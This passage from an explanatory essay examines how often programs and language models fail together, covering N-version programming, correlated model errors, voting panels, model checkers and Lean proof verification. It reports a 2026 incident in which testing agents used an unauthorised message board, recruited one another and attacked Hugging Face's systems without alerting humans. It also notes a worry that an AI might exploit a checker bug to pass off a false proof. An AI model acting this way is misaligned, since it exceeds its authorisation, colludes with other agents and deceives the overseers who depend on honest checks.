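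He and Miguel Revilla, who ran the website, then repeated the analysis for 60 more problems. In the least reliable pools, pairs failed 19 times less often than single programs. Pairs failed 68 times less often when single programs failed on 0.1% to 1% of inputs, and 135 times less often when single programs failed on 0.01% to 0.1%. If failures had been independent, pairs in that last group would have failed 1,000 to 10,000 times less often. The pairs in Knight and Leveson's experiment fit the pattern, since their counts imply that pairs failed on average about 54 times less often than single programs, which failed on 0.07% of inputs.

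A given error correlation matters more when failures are rare, so the fact that the unreliable programs failed almost independently doesn't mean they were more diverse. If each program fails 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.01 hardly changes how often both fail. If each fails 0.01% of the time, the same correlation accounts for nearly all joint failures, and both programs fail together only about 100 times less often than one fails alone.

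On average, joint failures became rarer roughly in proportion to single failures. But the results varied widely between problems, and in some the gain from pairing programs shrank as the programs improved. In one of these, programs had to find the last non-zero digit of a factorial. The most reliable of the faulty programs all failed on the same input, 9375, so pairing them did not reduce failures.

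Using different programming languages helped only a little. A pair with one program in C and one in Pascal had a gain about 13% larger than a randomly mixed pair, although Pascal programmers made far fewer mistakes in loops. The figure of 100 may not hold for large industrial systems, because all of these programs were short and removing bad programs from a pool only roughly imitates better engineering.

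### The same question for code written by language models

N-version programming never spread far beyond specialised, safety-critical uses, partly because paying several teams to write the same program is expensive. Language models have made extra versions cheap. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such versions fail independently. The study had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The first asked only for a solution, the second asked the model to reason step by step, and the third asked for something unconventional.

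They discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, much as Knight and Leveson had used an acceptance test. They ran the rest on about 30 further tests per problem, two thirds of them edge cases such as the largest permitted input. For an average problem, 66% of the pairs of faulty programs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce on the ordinary tests, and 72% did on the edge cases.

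An average program that had survived the filter solved 88% of problems completely. Majority votes of three programs solved 90%, and votes of five solved 91%. Nogueira and colleagues compared these gains with what voting would have achieved if failures were independent, and found that three versions captured 43% of the possible gain and five captured 44%. For three versions, the share depended on what the programs had in common:

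| What varied | Share of possible gain when it was the same for all three | Share of possible gain when it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt style | 41% | 44% |

Using different models made the most difference, and all 12 models benefited more from being combined with other models than with more copies of themselves. Asking a model for an unconventional solution barely changed where it failed. It also mattered which models were combined. The pair with the least correlated failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain with three versions and 69% with five.

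Even so, no combination beat the best model. Counting only programs that passed the filter, the most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, solved 97% of problems, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. Someone choosing between these models would have done better to use GPT-OSS alone and spend the money saved on testing.

By the same measure, the average trio in Knight and Leveson's experiment captured about 95% of the gain that independence would have given. The comparison is loose because Knight and Leveson scored every input separately, whereas a program in the 2026 study had to pass every test for a problem, including many chosen to be difficult. Still, the human-written programs lost little of the benefit despite being far from independent, while the models' programs lost more than half of it.

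The 2026 study estimated what independence would achieve by treating all tests within a category as equally hard. According to the Eckhardt and Lee model, even completely isolated developers would fall short of that estimate because some tests are harder than others, so the shortfall doesn't by itself show that the models solve problems in similar ways. The gap between 27% for one model and 44% for several is better evidence that each model has its own pattern of failures. The study left out the largest frontier models, so its exact percentages probably don't apply to them. Among the models tested, the stronger ones' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but multiple programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

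Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, many programs repeated a calculation step by step where a direct formula would have worked, and they failed on the same large inputs. In another, which asked whether values on a grid were connected, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure. Most shared the same underlying fault of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Similarly, Knight and Leveson's four programs with the cosine mistake rarely failed on the same input. A vote can benefit from such differences, but programs that share a misconception may fail together much more often if the inputs change.

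## How often do today's AI models make the same mistakes?

Language models also make the same mistakes outside programming. Researchers have measured this in general knowledge, law, mathematics, science and judging text, usually with multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to see whether two models gave the same wrong answer.

A backup doesn't help when both models fail, and a vote suffers most when their wrong answers also match. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often both models fail when at least one does, and how often their answers match when both fail.

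### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, mostly using data from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The one from Stanford University's Helm project covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

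Some models from different companies made almost identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both got about 22% of the Helm questions wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. A buyer who relied on company names would have assumed that the models were diverse.

The same researchers had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter of the combinations by hand. Measured against the human ratings, the errors of two average models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. The researchers also simulated 20 employers hiring for the same job, each of which used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each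 employer had ranked applicants independently at random. But employers with perfect judgement would also reject many of the same people, so we can't tell how much of the 20% is due to shared mistakes and how much to shared good judgement.

Two accurate models often agree just because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similarity measure that corrects for this. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 81% of questions and give the same wrong answer on another 0.3%, so they would agree on 81.3%. If they actually agree on 88%, that is 6.7 percentage points more than expected by chance, out of a possible 18.7, which gives a similarity of 0.36. The full measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option,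 so it also accounts for the models' confidence.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the answering models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. The bias extended to similar models from other developers, so choosing a judge from another company doesn't necessarily remove it.

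### Panels of models and panels of people

Kohli's panel had nine models from seven developers. In two of the three tests, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. Each test had 1,000 items, and 100 people had labelled each item. Kohli treated the most common human label as the correct answer.

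| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Majority vote of nine models | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Predicted vote with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective votes from nine models | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Effective votes from ten people | 5.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. An operator who treated unanimous answers as certain would have been wrong about one time in eleven.

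Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the output barely changed the effective number of votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it from 2.18 to 1.94. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the panel more accurate.

The human panels had ten members and the model panel nine, but that explains little of the difference. The human figures imply an average error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, less than half that of the models. A bigger problem with the comparison is that people supplied the answer key. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading becomes the correct answer, while a reading that only the models share counts as a shared error. On the MNLI items that all nine models got wrong, about half of their mistakes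 were incorrect answers of "contradiction". The models may have been using a stricter or looser definition of the word than the human annotators. The comparison shows that models depart from the human consensus together, but it is weaker evidence that people make more independent mistakes about facts.

People with legal training wrote and checked the answer key for the Colombian-law benchmark, on which a vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model. If the models' errors on its 305 multiple-choice questions had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time instead of 84.3%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that voting does not help, which is true if the alternative is the best model. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was 75%, so it would have been a good choice for a buyer who didn't know which model was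 best.

Chen found that, among equally good models, combining votes from different models beat combining repeated answers from one model by an average of 2.7 points. The advantage ranged from one to five points across all 60 random divisions of the data. However, the result came from one group of six models on one benchmark, and another way of combining the votes gave a smaller gain that wasn't statistically significant.

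How similar two models look depends on the task. In Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most correlated errors of any pair on MNLI, at 0.60. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between a Claude and a Gemini model. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90 with one another. The measures and model versions also differed, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference. Part of the forecasting figure probably comes from the measure itself, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

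### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen measured the all-fail rate directly on several tests:

| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | All-fail rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 298 | 13 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | below 3% |
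| Graduate science, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |

On the programming problems, the true all-fail rate was about 3.1 times the estimate from pairwise correlations, compared with 2.5 times on the first mathematics test. The programming ratio is based on only five all-fail problems, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.2. The gap grew with the size of the pool, as Chen's proof predicts. Limiting the pool to one model per company did not remove the gap.

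An earlier version of Chen's analysis put the mathematics gap at 32 times. That figure was wrong because the analysis used the ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong scores in a formula that needs the correlation between the underlying difficulty scores, which is higher. Anyone who estimates joint failures from published correlations could make the same mistake.

The all-fail rates probably overstate the problem for the strongest systems of late 2026. Chen left out models designed to reason at length before answering, and the best model in the pool solved only 83.6% of the first set of mathematics problems. A pool of stronger models would probably have fewer questions that every model gets wrong, but the rates can't be used to predict how correlated the remaining errors would be.

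### Are some questions just hard?

Kohli tested whether the panel's errors were correlated because some items were harder than others, which is the source of shared failures in the Eckhardt and Lee model. Kohli measured each item's difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed about it, then shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty. If difficulty explained the correlation, shuffling would have left it intact, but it fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

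Kohli's result rules out difficulty for people as the main explanation for shared mistakes, but some items may still be hard for language models in particular. Under Eckhardt and Lee's definition, an item's difficulty would be the share of models that get it wrong. A sentence that people find easy but most models misread would then count as difficult, but calling it difficult only restates that the models share a weakness.

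Models can't answer some questions without more information. Among the ten hardest questions on Colombian law, two referred to an official resolution that the models had not received, and another depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent to be in their training data. Adding more models of the same kind wouldn't help in either case, but giving one model the missing document might.

### Tempting options, wrong keys and answer format

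Kim and colleagues compared agreement on errors with random choice among the wrong options. Models can easily exceed that baseline, because test writers try to make some wrong options attractive. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts three quarters of wrong answers and the other two split the rest equally. When two models that choose independently are both wrong, they will then give the same answer 59% of the time, almost exactly the average on Helm. Those results therefore can't show whether a typical pair has anything in common beyond favoring the same wrong options as other models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* accounts for this by estimating, from all the other models, how often wrong answers to each question match.

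A tempting wrong option harms a vote among models as much as any other common cause of error. When models got a question on Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On two of the five questions that every model failed, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", and models tended to choose a specific option instead.

A preference for certain answer letters could also make models' errors coincide, but it is unlikely to explain much of the overlap among strong models. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) reordered the answer options and found a pattern across 24 models that followed the letter rather than the content, but the pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Letter preference cannot explain the overlap in Kohli's panel, because those models had to answer in words.

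When an answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly appear to fail together. One of the ten hardest Colombian questions had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)", an error that experts missed in several rounds of review. To avoid such faults in the programming test, Chen kept only problems whose published solution passed the grader. The main mathematics test had only 17 questions that every model failed, so a few wrong keys would change the rate noticeably.

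Chen also removed the answer options from the science questions to test the effect of format. Average accuracy among the 11 models that took both versions fell from 66% to 51%, and the all-fail rate rose from zero to 12.7%. Tempting options therefore can't be the only cause of shared failure. The result also suggests that multiple-choice tests hide shared ignorance. If 52 models guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them miss is about one in three million.

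The size of the format effect is less certain. The multiple-choice pool had 52 models and the free-response pool had 18, and all the models in a larger pool are less likely to get the same question wrong. Five language models also graded the free responses, and the result depended on how many of them had to accept an answer. Every model got the same three of the 79 questions wrong under the most lenient rule, and the same 19 under the strictest.

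### Shared developers and training data

Using models from different companies would not remove most of their shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and by 2.2 points on Helm. Having the same base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only one of the three datasets that recorded architecture. These increases are modest compared with the agreement between unrelated models.

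Other studies also found that models' errors are only slightly less correlated between companies than within them. In Kohli's panel, the average MNLI correlation was 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes. Chen found correlations of 0.53 within companies and 0.46 between them on a mixed set of questions, and a smaller difference on a harder set.

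Together these results rule out company-specific methods as the main cause. Shared training data could still be the cause, because different companies may train on much of the same text. None of these studies tested this directly, which would require varying the training data while keeping accuracy the same. Goel and colleagues similarly note that establishing the causes of their own results would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

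Copies of one model have exactly the same training, and companies now run thousands of them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face's systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The incident is only partly a case of near-identical agents failing together, because the agents came from several models and recruited and instructed one another, which could also have spread the failures. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. If OpenAI was counting on one agent to report the others, running many of them gave it no protection.

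### Are models becoming more alike as they improve?

On both leaderboards, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on wrong answers, even after controlling for developer and, on Hugging Face, for architecture and size. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about five percentage points more on Hugging Face and 13 points more on Helm. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy, including within individual subjects, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Because the two studies share a leaderboard, their findings are not entirely independent.

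Convergence is one explanation, but wrong answer keys could produce the same trend. Suppose 2% of the questions have a wrong key, so that both models are always marked wrong on them, and the models err independently on the rest. The faulty questions then make up 8% of the questions both models are marked wrong on if each model scores 50%, and 75% if each scores 90%. Strong models would mostly give the same, correct answer to the faulty questions, so their measured agreement on errors would rise even if they shared no real weakness. Tempting wrong options could have a similar effect if improvement removes scattered errors first. Neither study's measure can distinguish these possibilities from convergence.

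The Colombian benchmark can't answer the question either. Its strongest models clustered tightly, with Claude Opus closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet, but the clustering used raw agreement, which counts shared correct answers as well as shared errors. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, however different their errors are.

In Nogueira and colleagues' programming study, which used hidden tests to grade answers and gave no options to choose from, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The opposite trend on multiple-choice tests may therefore not hold for other kinds of work. Even on multiple-choice tests, two better models can have more correlated errors and still fail together less often, because each fails less.

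## When does a checker catch a generator's errors?

A checker only has to recognise a wrong answer, which can be much easier than finding the right one. Checking a completed Sudoku grid, for example, only means looking for repeated digits, while solving the puzzle takes a search. So one model might catch another's errors even on questions it couldn't have answered itself. But on many tasks a model checks an answer by working through the problem again, and a weakness it shares with the generator can then make it approve the error.

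### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure a checker's usefulness by its verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of the generator. Suppose the generator is right on a share a of questions, and the checker accepts a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. (So f is the false acceptance rate and 1 − t is the false alarm rate.) Of all the answers, a share a·t are right and accepted, and a share (1 − a)·f are wrong and accepted. This gives:

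accuracy of accepted answers = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

Subtracting a and simplifying gives:

verifier gain = a(1 − a)(t − f) / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

Take a generator that is right 70% of the time and a checker that accepts 90% of right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 700 are right and the checker accepts 630 of those. The gain then depends on how many of the 300 wrong answers it also accepts:

| Share of wrong answers accepted | Answers accepted, right and wrong | Accuracy of accepted answers | Verifier gain |
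|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 630 + 270 | 70.0% | 0 points |
| 50% | 630 + 150 | 80.8% | 10.8 points |
| 20% | 630 + 60 | 91.3% | 21.3 points |
| 5% | 630 + 15 | 97.7% | 27.7 points |

The accuracy of a checker's verdicts is a poor guide to its value. In the first row, the checker accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so it might as well reject answers at random. Yet its verdicts are correct 66% of the time, and a checker that accepted everything would be correct 70% of the time.

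If a checker accepts a fraction t of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f. A checker that already accepts most right answers can't raise t much further, so nearly all further improvement must come from lowering f. The gain in accuracy also can't exceed the generator's error rate, so if the generator is right 95% of the time, checking can add at most five percentage points.

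A positive gain doesn't mean the system answers more questions correctly. In the second row, the checker rejects 70 right answers along with 150 wrong ones, and someone has to deal with those 220 questions. If the generator tries again until the checker accepts an answer, the result depends on why the generator failed. If every new attempt has a 70% chance of being right, accuracy rises to 80.8%. If the generator always gets the same 30% of questions wrong, the checker will eventually accept a wrong answer to each of them, and accuracy stays at 70%.

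Lu and colleagues tried this with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain predicted which pairs would improve most, and did so better with ten attempts than with three. This correlation can't show that the pairs improved by the full amount predicted.

### Checking your own work, a relative's or a stranger's

The main experiment covered 37 models from seven families on nine benchmarks, ranging from logic puzzles to factual recall. Each checker read a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned in writing and gave a verdict. Lu and colleagues compared how models checked their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from models in other families.

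Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems were no better at improving their own answers. More accurate models accepted a larger share of the wrong answers produced by themselves or their own family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own, as measured by software that compares the meaning of texts. Goel and colleagues likewise found that judges favour models similar to themselves.

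Training models to reason sharpened the contrast. The researchers compared two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models before and after such training. The trained versions solved more problems and became better at checking other families' answers, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves. One possible reason is that they already check their work while solving, so another check may add little. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by the newer Qwen models and 73% of those by DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the two older families.

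Gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for questions about science, social science or common knowledge. Checking a factual claim from memory requires the same knowledge as answering the question.

Some of the advantage of checking other model families may come from differences in generator strength. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong generator, but when it checks other families, the generators include much weaker ones. Weaker generators leave more errors to remove, and those errors may also be easier to spot. The averages that Lu and colleagues report don't separate this effect from models' leniency towards their own mistakes.

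### Better generators make errors that are harder to catch

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

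Suppose this checker accepts 95% of right answers and both generators are right 70% of the time. The verifier gain would then be 17 points for the first generator and 3 points for the second. This contrast exaggerates the effect of strength, because the second generator and the checker come from the same developer. But the same pattern appeared in all three subjects and with nearly every checker.

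Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a checker can notice without understanding the problem. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution reads well throughout. The researchers had another language model count superficial errors, and it found fewer in the solutions of stronger generators.

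Problem difficulty mainly affected false alarms. Checkers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, and on hard problems their own solutions were often wrong. In 39% of the false alarms on hard problems, the checker had made a mistake in its own solution. A checker that works this way is in effect a second generator, so its errors will be correlated with the first generator's for the same reasons that any two generators' errors are.

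A stronger checker didn't always help. With strong generators, GPT-4o improved results only slightly more than the small Qwen2.5-7B did. Weaker generators gained more. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, GPT-4o's checking cut the gap between a 9-billion-parameter model and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family from 10.3 points to 2.5.

More recent checkers did better on much harder material. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written the solutions. Then 29 models graded the same steps. The weaker ones marked almost everything correct. Llama-3.3-70B's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the incorrect ones. GPT-5 accepted about 94% of the correct steps and 21% of the incorrect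 ones. A strong enough checker can therefore catch most errors by frontier generators, at least in mathematics. The disappointing results for GPT-4o may be due more to that model's weaknesses than to the limits of checking.

Here too, the weakest generator's mistakes were the easiest for all three of these models to catch. That generator, Claude Sonnet 4, produced only four fully correct solutions out of 72. Gemini was worst at catching its own mistakes, and GPT-5 also found Gemini's mistakes the hardest to catch. Gemini's result may therefore reflect mistakes that were hard to spot rather than leniency toward its own work.

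Pandit and colleagues also argue that checking is still easier than solving, because on most problems a model graded a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had got right when solving. This is a low bar, because a checker that marks every step correct will grade exactly the same share correctly as the generator got right. A checker does better than that whenever it catches more errors than it raises false alarms.

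Letting a checker reason for longer helped more than asking it repeatedly. With more reasoning, the score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B rose from 60 to 71 on a scale that rewards both accepting correct steps and rejecting incorrect ones. Taking a majority vote of up to 16 quick verdicts from the same model barely changed its score.

### Are models lenient towards their own errors?

To learn when a checker catches a generator's errors, researchers have to compare how different checkers treat the same errors. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers in a fresh session, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones and, the published scores imply, a little over 80% of the right ones. The models had answered about 41% of the questions correctly, and at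 these rates the verifier gain is between three and four percentage points.

Next, all six models judged the same wrong answers, drawn from all six, with no indication of which model had produced each one. Some checkers accept almost anything, and some generators make errors that every checker accepts, so Jin and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for both. All six checkers were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for comparable errors by other models. At those odds, a checker that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

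A model can be lenient towards its own mistakes without recognising its own work. It found its wrong answers plausible when it wrote them, and it is likely to find them plausible again. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), researchers showed a model wrong answers that it had not produced. It changed the answer 75% of the time when the error was hard to spot, 93% when it was easy to spot, and 99% when the answer was unrelated to the question. By the same logic, a checker from another company will be lenient towards any mistake that it would also have made.

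Jin and colleagues tested two remedies, and neither solved the problem. When they hid the proposed answer and had the model solve the problem from scratch, it made the same error, or a compatible one, 79% of the time. Methods that made the model pay more attention to the image helped only a little. The models' verdicts depended only weakly on the image. When the researchers replaced it with a similar one, 66% of the false acceptances and 70% of the correct ones remained.

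Asking a narrower question helped. In the MirageCheck method, the model first answers the question again without seeing the original answer. If the two answers differ, it identifies a visible feature that would tell them apart. A fresh session of the same model then looks only for that feature, without knowing either answer, and the recorded observation is used to decide whether the original answer stands. Acceptance of wrong answers fell to about 40%, but acceptance of right answers also fell, to about 62%, which means many more false alarms. At those rates, the verifier gain is about 11 points.

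MirageCheck wasn't enough to make the models correct themselves. When they revised their answers over five rounds using ordinary self-checking as feedback, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, it was nearly unchanged at 41.3%.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

A second model can be useful without judging whether an answer is correct. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) ran a second model on a generator's answer and measured how improbable each word was under the second model. They wanted to catch confident errors, which a generator's own uncertainty can't reveal.

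They scored each signal by how often it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. A coin toss would score 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the second model's surprise scored 73% on average and the generator's own uncertainty scored 59%. The best results came from pairs of models similar in size but from different families. For one such pair, the second model's surprise scored 90%, while the generator's uncertainty was no better than chance. Asking the second model whether the answer was correct did little better than chance.

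The advantage nearly disappeared on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the generator's own uncertainty was about as informative as the second model's surprise. With Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, which were almost equally accurate, the second model's surprise scored only 42%, while the generator's uncertainty scored 85%. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to knowledge gaps that both models share. A more capable second model gave a better signal on TriviaQA, but its relative ability made no difference on MMLU.

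The method takes little compute because the second model only reads the first model's answer. Having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two answers takes more compute but can work much better. On school arithmetic problems, that comparison scored 90%, while the surprise measure scored 62%. The models all had at most eight billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for larger ones.

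### The same model with more to go on

Some models can judge their own answers well. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), Qwen-7B's judgments of its own answers to science questions scored about 89% on the same scale, compared with 56% for the average probability it had assigned to the words in each answer. A DeepSeek model of similar size did not show the same ability. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training small models to check their own solutions made them much more accurate at it, and also better at checking another model's.

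Reviewing work in a fresh session seems to help little. In Song's experiment with planted errors, Claude's reviews were about as good in the session that had produced the material as in a new one. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 43% of the errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 57%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models.

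A model can catch more of its own errors if it has evidence that it didn't use the first time. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on office tasks such as preparing financial reports and spreadsheets. Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task ten times, and then the same model picked the best attempt and corrected it. It had no answer key, but it could open the source files, recalculate figures and run code.

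Comparing the attempts with one another was not enough to catch the errors. On tasks from banking, law and consulting, all ten of Claude's attempts agreed on 917 points and were wrong on 34% of them. Where the attempts differed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common version was right only 47% of the time. A majority vote raised the average score by less than one point for either model.

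Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the checker two separate jobs. In one session it looked for evidence to settle disagreements between the attempts, and in another it tried to disprove the points on which they all agreed. They illustrate this with a report on a company's revenue. Two attempts take the figure from a draft and a third takes it from the final accounts, so the checker can settle which is right from the version history. All three give the amount in dollars when it should be in euros, and the checker can find that error only by looking up the currency in the source.

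The full procedure raised the average score by 6.2 points for Gemini and 6.4 for Claude. More than four of those points came from selecting the best attempt without correcting it. A checker with the same files and tools, but without the two jobs or a written list of common faults, achieved about half the gain from selection alone. So access to evidence helped, but the checker also needed to be told where to look.

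Errors that all ten attempts shared were still hard to find. On tasks where the attempts agreed, the procedure's choice scored only 0.6 points above the average attempt, compared with 6.1 points where they disagreed. In about 70% of the shared errors that the checker missed, it had verified a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step. When the researchers let the model extend its list of faults by studying past failures, two separate runs produced the rule that getting the same number again doesn't confirm it.

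The experiment didn't compare the model with a checker from another family, so it doesn't show that a second model would be unnecessary. People also supplied the starting list, so some of the checker's independence came from them.

### Running the code and checking the proof

Running a program can catch errors that a model reviewing the code would miss. The reviewer has to predict what the program will do, and a misconception it shares with the programmer can make that prediction wrong. Running the program shows what it actually does, so a wrong program fails the test however well written it is, provided that the test includes an input on which it goes wrong.

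Even simple tests can filter out many faulty programs. Nogueira and colleagues used three basic tests, which removed 41% of programs. About 88% of the remaining programs were fully correct. This implies that roughly 52% of the original programs were fully correct, for a verifier gain of about 36 points. Many of the rejected programs probably had crude faults, but few of the model checkers described above come close to that gain.

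Tests miss errors that occur only on inputs they leave out, and they can be built on the same assumptions as the program. In the number-sequence problem that van der Meulen studied, the sample inputs put the smaller number first, so they could not expose programs that relied on that order.

A formal proof can cover every case at once. In 2025, Pandit and colleagues gave a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something hard to verify. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. It is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to review by reading. But it is written in Lean, a language in which every step has to follow fixed logical rules, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against those rules, regardless of how persuasive the reasoning sounds.

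The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof within a day because experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, the code compiled without errors, it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the individual results, including the replay of all 175,187 modules through Lean's kernel.

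Using several checkers applies N-version programming to the checker itself. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that people found few serious bugs for many years, then found several in a short period in 2026, in Lean's kernel and in other checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people also worried that an AI might exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof, though Breitner hadn't seen one try without being asked. In response, Breitner wrote a checker with its own machine-checked proof of correctness, and the communities used it on the Riemann proof.

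Adding more proof checkers can't protect against a wrong theorem statement, because they all check the same one. The release also includes theorems about a related family of functions, whose statements Alpöge had to supply. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through these statements clause by clause and shows how much depends on small details. In two of them, changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" would make the statement false. A mistake that excluded too many cases could instead leave a valid proof of a weaker theorem, which every checker would accept. Only a person who knows what the theorem is supposed to mean would notice the mistake.

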